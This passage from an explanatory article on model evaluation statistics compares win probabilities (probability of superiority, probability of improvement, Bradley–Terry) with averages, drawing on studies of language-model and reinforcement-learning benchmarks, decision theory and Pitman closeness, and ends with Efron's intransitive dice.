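Comparing models item by item can also reveal changes that cancel out in the average. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran older and newer versions of two small open models ten times on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The newer Qwen model (Qwen3 8B) got 47.7% of answers right, and the older one (Qwen2.5 7B) got 44.9%. Cacioli then divided the change in each question's pass rate by an estimate of the measurement error, a method clinical psychologists use to judge whether an individual patient has really changed.

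By this test, 306 items improved and 254 got worse. That is a net gain of 52 items, although 560 changed. The other 1,440 showed no reliable change, mostly because both versions always passed them or always failed them.

The item win rate hides these changes almost as well as the average does. Comparing individual runs gives 0.5 + 0.028/2 = 0.514. If we instead treat each item's pass rate as a single score and count items without a reliable change as ties, we get (306 + 720)/2,000 = 0.513. Either figure would also fit an update that changed very few items. Readers can see the changes only if the evaluator reports wins and losses separately, and Cacioli recommends publishing the share of changed items next to the average.

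Some of these changes are probably noise. Cacioli uses one error estimate for all items, so a change of two runs in ten counts as reliable for Qwen, even though an item with a true pass rate of 50% could easily move that far by chance. But 84% of the changed Qwen items moved by at least four runs in ten, and the median change was nine in ten.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance would produce, and the 254 losses did not exceed the resulting threshold of 299. This is weaker evidence against real losses than it sounds, because the test seems to check the balance of gains and losses rather than whether items changed. Choosing the direction of each of the 560 changes by coin toss would give almost exactly the same threshold.

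The results for Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, are harder to use because the paper's counts imply 426 changed items in some places and 591 in others. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, again with scores rising on many items and falling on many others.

The losses varied by subject. The newer Qwen improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, while the newer Llama got worse in physics. A lawyer who switched to the newer Qwen because of its higher average could have gotten worse answers. All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones may change either less or more between versions.

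Finding the items that got worse takes repeated runs. Cacioli compared the Llama results with a single run per item in which the model always chose its most likely next token. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 items they flagged as changed had not reliably changed.

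## Why have researchers proposed win probabilities in place of averages?

Researchers give four main reasons for counting wins. A win probability doesn't require a common scale across tasks, can't be dominated by a few extreme results, accounts for the spread of scores, and may be easier for people without statistical training to understand. In machine learning, two papers from 2021 were a major source of the first three reasons. Both are about choosing between training methods rather than between finished models.

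### Tasks with different scales

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers often test such programs on dozens of video games with different scoring scales. To average across games, they first rescale the scores, typically so that random play gets 0 and an average human player gets 1.

The ranking can then depend on the reference player. Suppose method A scores 200 on one game and 4 on another, while method B scores 100 and 10, so each method wins one game regardless of the reference. If random play scores 0 on both games and the human reference player scores 100 and 10, the rescaled means are 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B. If the human instead scores 1,000 on the first game, the means are 0.3 and 0.55, and B is ahead.

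Rescaling can also let one game dominate the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined published results on 55 Atari games and found two algorithms with rescaled scores above 50 on a James Bond game. A score of 50 adds as much to the mean as human-level play on 50 other games.

One of the measures they suggest is the probability of improvement. For each task, it compares every training run of method X with every training run of method Y, counting ties as half. It then averages the results over the M tasks:

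$$\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_M}{M},$$

where $p_m$ is X's win probability on task m.

Each game contributes at most 1/M to this number, and scores are compared only within the same game. It is an item win rate, as described earlier, with a whole game as the item. But the probability of superiority θ would compare A's score on one game with B's score on another, so it requires a common scale, as the average does.

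### Interquartile means and performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues suggest the probability of improvement only as a supplement. They mainly recommend the interquartile mean, which is still a kind of average. It leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They also suggest the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. Scores above the target count as zero shortfall.

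Suppose a method gets rescaled scores of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 50 on eight games. The table shows how changing the best or worst score affects each measure.

| | Original scores | Best score 1.5 instead of 50 | Worst score −50 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6.65 |

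The median and the interquartile mean both ignore extreme scores, whether high or low. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean because it uses half of the scores, which makes it more precise than the median, and because the median would not change even if the scores on nearly half the games were zero. The optimality gap still reflects how large failures are, though it ignores the size of successes.

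The researchers also recommend plotting a performance profile, a curve that shows what share of training runs scored above each possible value. One method stochastically dominates another if its curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere. With many tasks, the curves usually cross. On the Atari games, for example, the algorithm IQN had more scores above high thresholds than Rainbow did, but fewer above thresholds below 2.

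Much of the paper is about the role of chance in results, rather than the choice of measure. Training is expensive, so most papers on a benchmark of 26 Atari games had used three or five training runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each and drew smaller samples from the results. They concluded that comparing medians reliably on this benchmark would take about 50 to 100 training runs, more than most research groups can afford.

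They then checked published claims that one algorithm beat another on Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests whether a program can cope with new situations. For each pair of algorithms, they calculated the probability of improvement from ten training runs per game. The probability was only 50 to 70% for many of the claimed improvements, and only 40 to 50% for one.

A probability of improvement of 0.6 means that the new method wins 60% of comparisons between training runs, but it is easy to misread as a 60% chance that the new method is better on average. A real and precisely measured improvement can produce a value like this. Agent A's lead in the invented example gives a θ of only 0.64. To judge whether an improvement might be due to chance, a reader needs the confidence interval, which Agarwal and colleagues also report.

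They also caution that the measure ignores the size of an improvement. A method that does 1% better on every task gets the same value as one that does 100% better on every task.

### A threshold for wins

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues make a more direct case for replacing the comparison of averages. They studied five learning tasks: classifying images, dividing images into regions, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. For each task and each source of randomness, they trained a model 200 times, varying only that source. The choice of training data caused the most variance. The network's random starting point generally caused less than half as much, although many researchers varied nothing else. The total variation was about as large as the typical published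 improvement.

They then used the means and variances from these experiments to simulate comparisons between two training methods, A and B, with results from 50 random splits of the data into training and test sets. The simulations varied the true probability that A beats B from 0.4 to 1. A false positive meant declaring A better when it had no real advantage, and a false negative meant failing to declare A better when it truly beats B at least 75% of the time.

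| Rule for declaring A better | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A single result from each method, fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Difference between averages, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of pairs that A wins, threshold of 75% | about 5% | about 30% |

The 75% rule uses a confidence interval for A's share of wins. The lower end must be above 0.5, so that chance is an unlikely explanation for A's lead, and the upper end must be above 0.75, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter.

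The difference between 90% and 30% looks like strong evidence against averages, but Bouthillier and colleagues attribute most of it to the threshold. The rule for averages required a lead of about two standard deviations, which they had chosen to match the typical published improvement. If scores are normal, a lead of that size corresponds to a win probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.995}{\sqrt 2}\right)\approx 0.92.$$

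A win probability of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of only 0.95 standard deviations. The rule for averages would therefore miss most improvements with win probabilities between 0.75 and 0.92, however many training runs it used. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that a t-test, which also compares averages, avoids this problem by setting its threshold from the variance and the sample size.

A practical advantage of win probabilities is that a threshold of 75% of wins means the same thing on a noisy benchmark as on a quiet one. A sensible threshold for a difference between averages depends on how noisy the benchmark is, which researchers often don't know in advance. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the 75% threshold worked well on all five tasks, but they say the research community would have to agree on the value.

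Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover finished models that people reach through an API, a service that lets them send requests to a model without controlling how it was trained. They analyze what would happen if someone trained the model again. API customers can't retrain the model, so only the test data can vary. Most people who compare commercial language models have only this kind of access.

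### Do people understand wins more easily?

*Are Common Language Effect Sizes Easier to Understand Than Traditional Effect Sizes?* (Brooks, Dalal and Nolan, 2014) reports the first experiments on McGraw and Wong's claim that the common-language effect size is easier for lay readers to understand. Participants who read about the effectiveness of training programmes found this measure, and another display designed for lay readers, easier to understand and more useful than a correlation coefficient or its square. They also rated the programmes as more effective, and were willing to pay more for them, when the results were presented in either of these two ways.

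This shows that people felt they understood the number better, but not that they did. They might also have been willing to pay more because the format made every programme look better than it was. *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics* (2018) reports similar results from 172 American adults, who read about how well a college admissions test predicts grades. These participants also rated their own understanding, and the common-language effect size did no better than two other displays for lay readers. A dissertation supervised by Brooks, *Comprehension and Interpretation of Common Language Effect Size Displays* (2019), measured four types of comprehension and found that the format affected only two of them.

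*Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) provides better evidence, from four experiments with nearly 5,000 people. Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther, with a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars" for the winner. They could rent a better boulder that slides 104 metres on average instead of 100. Distances vary with a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the better boulder wins 57% of the time. Renting it is therefore worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who only wants to maximise expected winnings.

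People who saw a graph of the two means with 95% confidence intervals thought the better boulder would win about 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues suspect that these people mistook the narrow uncertainty about each mean for the much wider variation between individual slides. In the second experiment, everyone saw this graph and named a price, and then some learned that they could expect to win 57 contests out of 100. Learning this cut the error in their prices by 53% on average. Two other explanations did about as well, with no statistically significant difference. One stated how much individual slides vary, and the other gave a comparison with how often a random 16-year-old American woman is taller than a random 15-year-old.

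The win probability corrected a real misunderstanding, but other ways of describing the spread also corrected it. The contest also suited the win probability, because the winner took the whole prize and the margin didn't matter. If the prize had been a dollar per metre, participants would have needed only the 4-metre difference between the means to set a price. Kim and colleagues list the winner-takes-all prize among the limits of their study.

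Other experiments have had mixed results on which statistics readers prefer. In the first of three studies in Hanel and Mehler's *Beyond Reporting Statistical Significance*, 297 people in the United Kingdom rated the probability of superiority 4.39 out of 7 for informativeness. They rated a bare statement that a difference was "statistically significant" 4.71, but the two ratings didn't differ significantly. Across all three studies, people preferred Cohen's U3, which is the share of one group that scores above the other group's mean.

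Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis (2021), in *How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?*, found that 250 teachers in England rated U3 at 3.32 out of 7, against 4.74 for average scores on a national test they knew well. The study didn't include the probability of superiority, but its result suggests that readers who already know a scale may prefer results in its own units. Engineers who use a benchmark every week are probably such readers.

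Readers may also dismiss small effects. In *How Small Is "Meaningful"?*, Giner-Sorolla and Frank (2025) asked two samples of Americans (265 and 1,550 people) to judge common-language effect sizes. A majority agreed that an effect was "real" only at a correlation of around 0.3, which is a win probability of about 0.67 for two equally large groups with normal scores. Many real differences between AI models are smaller, including A's lead in the invented example.

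### Current use in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers still use the tools from 2021. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the interquartile mean, performance profiles and the probability of improvement. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) summarises its results with the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

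The probability of improvement still depends on how each training run is scored. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), a new method has a 0.94 probability of beating an established one when each run is scored by the highest share of games it won at any point in training. The probability is 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.95, when runs are scored by the share they won at the end of training.

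Some papers also test the probability of improvement against the wrong value. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) calls an improvement statistically significant because the interval for this probability excludes zero. But two equally good methods have a value of 0.5, so an interval above zero shows only that the new method sometimes wins. Testing against zero would be right if the paper had first subtracted 0.5 from the probability.

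The interquartile mean has a drawback that matters more for rare failures, which is that it can exclude the runs that failed. *SUN* (2026), a paper on methods for exploring unfamiliar environments, reports one variant that ranks second by the interquartile mean but fifth by the median for one of its two measures. Some of that variant's training runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean excluded those runs.

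Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to how people read the confidence interval around the interquartile mean. The interval is now one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty, but like a standard error, it doesn't describe how much training runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood trained two common algorithms 100 times each on 59 control tasks, and only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of one algorithm's training runs failed, and even a range of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include the failures. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would reveal these failures but would miss a failure that happens in 1% of training runs.

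### Does the argument carry over to language models?

Researchers who work on statistics for language models have mostly kept the concern about chance but not the win probability. Miller, Abbas and colleagues, and Mandujano Reyes all recommend comparing mean scores on shared questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software package that reports the difference in accuracy between two models with a confidence interval. In a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for all 36 possible comparisons.

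*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, and it also compares means. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result without accounting for the fact that they answered the same problems. Pairing their answers by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. These methods address much of the complaint about noisy averages without counting wins.

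Hariri, Samandar and colleagues take a Bayesian approach in *Don't Pass@k*, combining the observed results with a starting assumption to give a range of plausible success rates. They allow more than two grades of outcome, but still rank models by an estimated average. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing from the same year found that typical evaluations understate the uncertainty in such averages, reporting standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

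Some software engineering research still uses win probabilities, usually alongside a mean. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) uses Cliff's delta to compare how well seven language models write code for artificial and real projects. It also reports the difference in means because Cliff's delta doesn't measure the size of the difference. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) compares two models on HumanEval with a Mann-Whitney test and Cliff's delta, and also gives an interval for the difference in mean success rates.

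The SafeLLM4SE comparison treats each complete pass through the 164 problems as one score, so a model wins by solving more problems in a pass. Suppose two models solve 82% and 80% of the problems on average, and each model's score varies between passes with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The better model then wins about 92% of comparisons between complete passes. If the evaluator instead compares a single pass/fail result from each model, the better model's win probability is 51%, which is the more informative figure for a user with one problem to solve.

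Most of the original argument is weaker for language models because their benchmarks usually have a fixed scale. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks scored between 0 and 1, so no single task can change a model's mean by more than about 1.5 percentage points, and an outlier like the James Bond score is impossible. The argument about spread also fails for pass/fail scores, because θ then gives the same information as the difference in pass rates. It applies better to graded scores, though an evaluator can also report the mean difference and the standard deviation separately.

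The case for win probabilities is stronger for a developer who can train many small models and wants to choose a training method, which is the situation Bouthillier and colleagues had in mind. It is also stronger when tasks are scored in different units, or when someone wants to combine many benchmarks into one ranking, as some win-based leaderboards do. If an agent's tasks are scored by the money it makes, one lucky trade can dominate the average. Counting wins prevents that, but it also counts a ruinous trade as just one loss.

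## When do the win probability and the average disagree, and which should decide?

Suppose model A scores 71 in 90% of its runs and 20 in the rest, while model B always scores 70. A wins nine comparisons out of ten, so its probability of superiority θ is 0.9. But its mean score is 0.9 × 71 + 0.1 × 20 = 65.9, about four points below B's. We would therefore choose A by win probability but B by average score.

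If B always scores 70, and A scores 71 in 90% of its runs and 20 in the rest, A wins by one point and loses by 50. Nine one-point wins offset one nine-point loss, so the means would be equal if A's bad runs scored 61. Below 61, B has the higher mean, but A's win probability, θ, stays at 0.9 for any bad score under 70. The reverse can also happen. If A scores 69 in 90% of its runs and 100 in the rest, it loses nine comparisons out of ten but has a mean of 72.1, which is higher than B's 70.

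### When the two measures must agree

If A's score distribution is B's shifted up by a fixed number of points, the win probability and the average both favour A, however skewed the distribution is. Two independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to come out in either order. Adding points to one of them turns some narrow losses into wins or ties and never turns a win into a loss, so θ rises above 0.5. The same is true whenever A's distribution stochastically dominates B's, because a score from A then has the same distribution as a score from B plus zero or more points.

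The two measures also agree for normal scores and pass/fail scores, as shown earlier. The difference between two normal scores is symmetric around its mean, and with pass/fail scores θ is a half plus half the difference in pass rates. For symmetric distributions other than the normal, the two measures can't favour different models, but θ can be exactly 0.5 when the means differ. If B always scores 70 and A scores 61 or 81 equally often, A's mean is 71 but each model wins half the time.

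Outside these cases, skewed scores or distributions of different shapes can make the measures disagree, but only if the gap between the means is small relative to the spread. If the difference between two scores has mean $m > 0$ and standard deviation $s$, a standard inequality (Cantelli's) says that the chance of a difference of zero or less is at most

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+m^2}.$$

This is below one half whenever $m$ is larger than $s$, so a model whose average lead exceeds one standard deviation of the difference must also win most comparisons. In the opening example, B leads by only 4.1 points and the standard deviation is 15.3, so the average and the win probability can disagree. They could also disagree for the invented agents from the first section, whose means of 75 and 70 differ by 5 points, with a standard deviation of the difference of 14.1. The two measures agree there only because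 the agents' scores are close to normal.

Most of these guarantees don't extend to the item win rate, which compares the models on the same item. The invented agents could have exactly the same normal distributions and A could still lose four items in five, as described earlier. The item win rate is guaranteed to agree with the average if the differences on individual items are symmetric, or if A's average lead is larger than the standard deviation of those differences. With pass/fail scores, both kinds of win probability agree with the average.

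### Net wins at every margin

A single curve contains both measures. Let D be A's score minus B's, and for every margin t from zero upward, take the chance that A wins by more than t and subtract the chance that B does:

$$h(t) = P(D > t) - P(D < -t).$$

At t = 0 this is A's net win rate, or Cliff's delta, which equals 2θ − 1. The area under the whole curve is the difference between the means:

$$\int_0^\infty h(t)\,dt = \mu_A - \mu_B.$$

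To see why, consider a win by 7 points. It counts towards P(D > t) for every t from 0 up to 7, so it contributes a strip of length 7 to the area. Averaging over all possible wins and losses gives

$$\int_0^\infty P(D>t)\,dt = E[\max(D,0)], \qquad \int_0^\infty P(D<-t)\,dt = E[\max(-D,0)],$$

where E stands for the mean. The first integral is the average amount by which A wins, counting losses as zero, and the other is the same amount for B. Subtracting one from the other leaves the mean of D.

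In the opening example, D is 1 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. The curve then consists of two flat pieces.

| Margin t | P(D > t) | P(D < −t) | Height of curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 to 50 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −4.9 |
| Above 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The areas add up to −4.1, which is 65.9 − 70. The curve starts high, but after one point it drops just below zero and stays there for the next 49. The win probability depends only on the starting height, while the average depends on the whole area.

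If the curve never crosses zero, the win probability and the average agree. For the invented agents, the curve is always positive. It starts at 0.28 and falls to 0.22 at a margin of 10 points, 0.11 at 20 and 0.03 at 30, and the area under it is 5. On a pass/fail test, the curve is a rectangle of width 1, so its height equals its area.

The identity also holds when both scores come from the same item. Changing how the scores are paired changes the shape of the curve, including its height at zero, but not the area under it. In the earlier 100-item example, A won 99 items by one point and lost the other by 99. The curve is at 0.98 up to a margin of one point and at −0.01 for the next 98 points, so the areas cancel.

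Some medical statisticians count a difference only if it is large enough to matter clinically, as in the "net benefit" that Ozenne (2024) describes in *Overview of the package BuyseTest*. The average gives every extra point of margin the same weight. Whether that is appropriate depends on how much each extra point matters to the person making the choice.

### How often rankings changed in practice

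Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, measured how often the choice of method changes a ranking. They collected 296 sets of results from systems for translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue. Each set contained one automatic metric's scores for several systems on the same items. They ranked the systems by mean, by median and with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from how often it scores higher than the others on the same item. With two systems, this model favours the one that wins more items.

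| Methods compared | Pairs of systems in a different order | Sets with a different best system | Sets with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Median and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 41% | 55% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, about 30%, for the share of sets in which the methods disagree about the best system. Both figures are much higher than the share of reversed pairs, probably because the best systems tend to perform similarly.

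Some of the reversed pairs were probably too close to call, since a paired t-test found a significant difference in only 41% of all pairs. But small samples can't explain all the reversals. The methods agreed more often on larger test sets, but the disagreement between the mean and Bradley–Terry levelled off above zero. On the captioning data, with 40,504 items, the two chose different best systems every time the metric was BLEU, which counts word sequences that a text shares with a human reference. On the two dialogue datasets, with 60 items each, they ordered 12% to 28% of pairs differently, depending on the metric.

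These systems are older than today's language models, and the percentages depend heavily on the metric. The results are still good evidence that the win probability and the average can disagree on real graded scores.

Peyrard and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with Bradley–Terry. One of their reasons is that the mean ignores which scores belong to the same item. It does, but pairing doesn't affect the difference between two means, as shown earlier. They also prove that the mean favours the system with the higher mean difference across items, while a pairwise count favours the one with the higher median difference. So when the two methods disagree about a pair of systems, it is because the differences are skewed.

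Their other main reason is that outliers can distort a mean. In their simulations with outliers, the mean did badly and Bradley–Terry did not. However, they created the outliers by shuffling scores between systems on up to 2.5% of items, so a very low score was not evidence about the system that received it, and ignoring it was right. When a low score comes from the system's own failure, ignoring it discards information about that system.

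They also consider a system that does slightly worse on many easy items but much better on a few hard ones. A pairwise count puts this system behind. They reply that if hard items matter more, the test should contain more of them, and that relying on the mean to correct an unrepresentative test is "peculiar". This is reasonable when the evaluator knows in advance which items matter. But in the opening example, A can have a bad run on any item, so choosing different items would not change its 90% win rate, and a test on which A failed most of the time would misrepresent how often it fails.

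### The expected-utility argument

Decision theory offers a general argument for taking the size of a difference into account. According to Birnbaum (2001), people before 1738 thought that a rational person should choose between gambles by their expected value, the average of the prizes weighted by their probabilities. The classic objection was the St Petersburg paradox, which involves a game where a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, but most people would rather have a modest sum than a chance to play.

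Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to average the utility of the prizes, meaning how much they are worth to the player, instead of the money. An extra coin is worth less to a rich player than to a poor one, so the game has a finite value. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern gave this idea a stronger foundation by showing that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z.

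This argument implies that a user choosing between two models should pick the one whose results have the higher average utility. If every point on the scale is worth the same to the user, that is the model with the higher mean score. If low scores do disproportionate harm, the user should convert the scores into utilities before averaging them.

We can also write the win probability, θ, as an average of utilities. If we replace each of A's scores with the share of B's scores that it beats, counting ties as half, the mean of these shares is θ. B's scores therefore determine what each of A's results is worth. If B always scores 70, scores of 71 and 100 are both worth 1, and scores of 69 and 20 are both worth 0. If B always scored 15, a score of 20 would be worth as much as a perfect one. Few users would value a result according to what some other model would have scored.

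The case for the average is stronger when a model will do many tasks and the gains and losses add up. Suppose A and B from the opening example each do n tasks, and we compare their total scores. For up to 50 tasks, A's total is higher only if A has no bad runs, because a single bad run loses more points than all its one-point wins add. The chance that A has no bad runs is 0.9ⁿ, or 53% for six tasks, 48% for seven and 12% for twenty. Someone who cares only about which model is more likely to come out ahead should choose A for a single task but B for seven or more.

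### The dispute over Pitman closeness

Statisticians have had a similar argument about estimators, which are rules for guessing an unknown quantity from data. They usually judge an estimator by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between its guesses and the true value. In 1937 E. J. G. Pitman proposed comparing two estimators by how often each is closer to the true value. This criterion, called Pitman closeness, is a win probability in which the smaller error wins and both estimators use the same data.

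The win probability and the average can disagree even in a textbook problem. To estimate a variance from n normally distributed measurements, a statistician divides the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by a number close to n. Dividing by n + 1 gives a smaller mean squared error than dividing by n. But Yatracos (2011), in *Pitman's Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D*, calculates that dividing by n gives the closer estimate 75.6% of the time with five measurements and 58.6% with fifty.

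With five measurements, the variance estimate has a mean squared error of 0.36 when we divide by n and 0.33 when we divide by n + 1, in units of the squared variance. Dividing by n + 1 makes every estimate smaller. This usually moves the estimate further from the truth, but it helps when dividing by n would give a value that is much too large. Those cases are a minority, but they include the largest errors, which squaring weights more heavily.

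The dispute peaked in 1993, when Robert, Hwang and Strawderman argued in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion* that statisticians should use the criterion "very cautiously, if ever". They objected that it can conflict with decision theory and that it can rank one estimator above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, a problem Pitman already knew about. By Yatracos's account, they also objected that the criterion may reflect only what happens in slightly more than half of cases.

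Other statisticians replied in the same journal. Casella and Wells hoped that people would stop using the criterion, and Robert and his co-authors agreed. C. R. Rao, who had revived interest in it around 1980, defended it. He changed the probabilities in one of their examples so that one estimator was closer to the truth with probability 1 − 10⁻²³, although the other still had the lower expected loss. Rao suggested that "a shrewd businessman" might prefer the almost certain winner. According to Yatracos, Robert and his co-authors did not respond to this point in their rejoinder.

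Rao's example is persuasive because an event with a probability of 10⁻²³ will almost certainly never happen to the businessman. It is less persuasive when the probability is larger or the choice is repeated. A person with one task can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million failure, but a company whose model does a million tasks a day should expect about one such failure daily. Rao wanted to include Pitman closeness alongside other criteria, except perhaps when the customer has a definite loss function, meaning a rule for how bad each error is.

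That exception shows the criterion's main advantage, which is that it needs less information about how bad each error is. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Pitman closest equivariant estimators under multivariate scale and location–scale models*, still use it partly because the best estimator by this criterion is the same for any loss function that meets mild conditions. They also found that the circles, which disappear in some problems with one unknown quantity, return when there are several, so they had to restrict which estimators they compared to remove them.

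### Contests in which only winning counts

The size of a difference doesn't matter if the winner takes the whole prize, as in the boulder-sliding experiment described earlier. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give the example of a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio does best over the next year. One portfolio pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, while another always pays $3 million. Both pay $3 million on average, but the riskier one pays more two times in three, so a broker who wants the reward should choose it.

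Researchers have disagreed since at least 1972 about whether it is rational to prefer the option more likely to win. That year, Pratt criticised such preferences and Blyth defended them. Butler and Pogrebna side with Blyth, noting that businesses do offer incentives that reward this preference. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, also conclude that the circular choices these preferences can produce may be justified.

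The expected-utility argument also applies to contests. The broker's utility comes from the reward for winning rather than the portfolio's value, so maximising the chance of winning maximises expected utility. The same may be true for a developer entering a model in a games tournament or a company using one to bid for a contract.

However, the relevant win probability is the one against the actual opponent. A company choosing between models A and B will compete with other companies, not with the model it rejected. Take the models from the opening example, and suppose the competitor always scores 60. Then A wins 90% of the time and B always wins. If the competitor always scores 70.5, A still wins 90% of the time but B never does. A's 90% win rate over B is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to decide which model to enter.

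### Scores that record only an order

An average also requires the gaps between scores to be meaningful. Many AI evaluations ask a language model to grade answers from 1 to 5, or to say whether one answer is slightly or much better than another. These scales are ordinal, meaning they record which grade is higher but not by how much. Anyone who averages the grades has to decide how far apart they are.

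*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of language models as judges, spaces its five ordered verdicts equally, which it acknowledges is a choice. Arena-Hard, the benchmark it examines, instead gives a strong preference three times the weight of a slight one, and a tie half the weight of a slight one. Both scoring rules led to the same conclusions in the paper's main comparisons.

The spacing between grades can change which model has the higher mean. Suppose model X always gets a grade of 3, while model Y gets a 4 in 90% of runs and a 1 in the rest. With equal spacing, Y's mean is 3.7 and X's is 3. But if a grade of 1 means that the answer was dangerous, the evaluator might value it at −10. Y's mean then falls to 2.6, below X's. Y's win probability is 0.9 with either spacing, because it depends only on the order of the grades.

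Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that averaging ordinal grades as if they were evenly spaced distorts comparisons, and that more data can't fix this. They don't recommend simply counting wins either. Their statistical model combines grades with head-to-head verdicts, estimates the spacing of the grades from the data, and allows for some judges being stricter than others. They keep the grades partly because a head-to-head verdict can show that one answer is better than another, but not that both are bad.

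Judges may still find it easier to compare two answers than to grade each one. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, tried both. All the average grades fell within one point of each other on a scale from 1 to 5, and most were above 4.3. Head-to-head verdicts separated the same models more clearly and put them in a different order. The paper recommends these verdicts for ranking and the grades for diagnosing problems. This suggests that a mean is of limited use when nearly every answer gets close to the top grade, though it isn't a direct test of averaging against counting, because the two procedures asked the judge to do different things.

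The ordinal argument is convincing when the evaluator knows nothing about the gaps between grades, but with severe failures the evaluator often knows something about them. An evaluator who knows that a 1 stands for a dangerous answer knows more than that it is lower than a 3, and the win probability doesn't use this knowledge. The average does require values for the grades, but they needn't be exact. In the example, X has the higher average whenever a grade of 1 is worth less than −6, so the evaluator only has to decide whether a dangerous answer is worse than that. If one model's grades stochastically dominate the other's, even this decision is unnecessary, because every spacing that respects the order of the grades gives the same ranking.

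### Publishing both measures

Some benchmarks report both a win rate and an average. One is *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), which tests forecasting models on 100 tasks, such as predicting energy demand or retail sales. The researchers note that the win rate ignores the size of differences and changes when someone adds a model to the benchmark. They therefore also calculate a skill score, which measures how much lower a model's forecasting error is than a simple baseline's. They divide the model's error on each task by the baseline's error, take the geometric mean of these ratios, and subtract the result from 1. Dividing by the baseline's error puts the tasks on a common scale, so the score can combine them and still reflect the size of differences.

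The skill score still limits the effect of large failures. The benchmark caps ratios at 100, and a model that crashes or runs out of time on a task gets the baseline's error. The geometric mean reduces the effect further, because halving the error on one task cancels out doubling it on another. Suppose a model has half the baseline's error on nine tasks and 100 times its error on a tenth. It wins 90% of its comparisons with the baseline and has a skill score of 0.15, so both measures rate it as better. The ordinary mean of the same ratios is 10.45, which would put the model's error at more than ten times the baseline's.

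## Can pairwise win probabilities rank more than two models?

Knowing which model wins each pairing doesn't always produce a ranking. With three or more models, each can beat the next in a circle, so that every model loses to some other. The statistician Bradley Efron designed four dice that do this:

| Die | Faces | Mean | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | B, with probability 2/3 |
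| **B** | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | C, with probability 2/3 |
| **C** | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | D, with probability 2/3 |
| **D** | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | A, with probability 2/3 |

A beats B whenever A rolls a 4, which is on four of its six faces. B beats C whenever C rolls a 2, which is also on four of its six faces. C always beats D when it rolls a 6 and beats it half the time when it rolls a 2, so its chance of winning is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. D always beats A when it rolls a 5 and beats it a third of the time when it rolls a 1, so its chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

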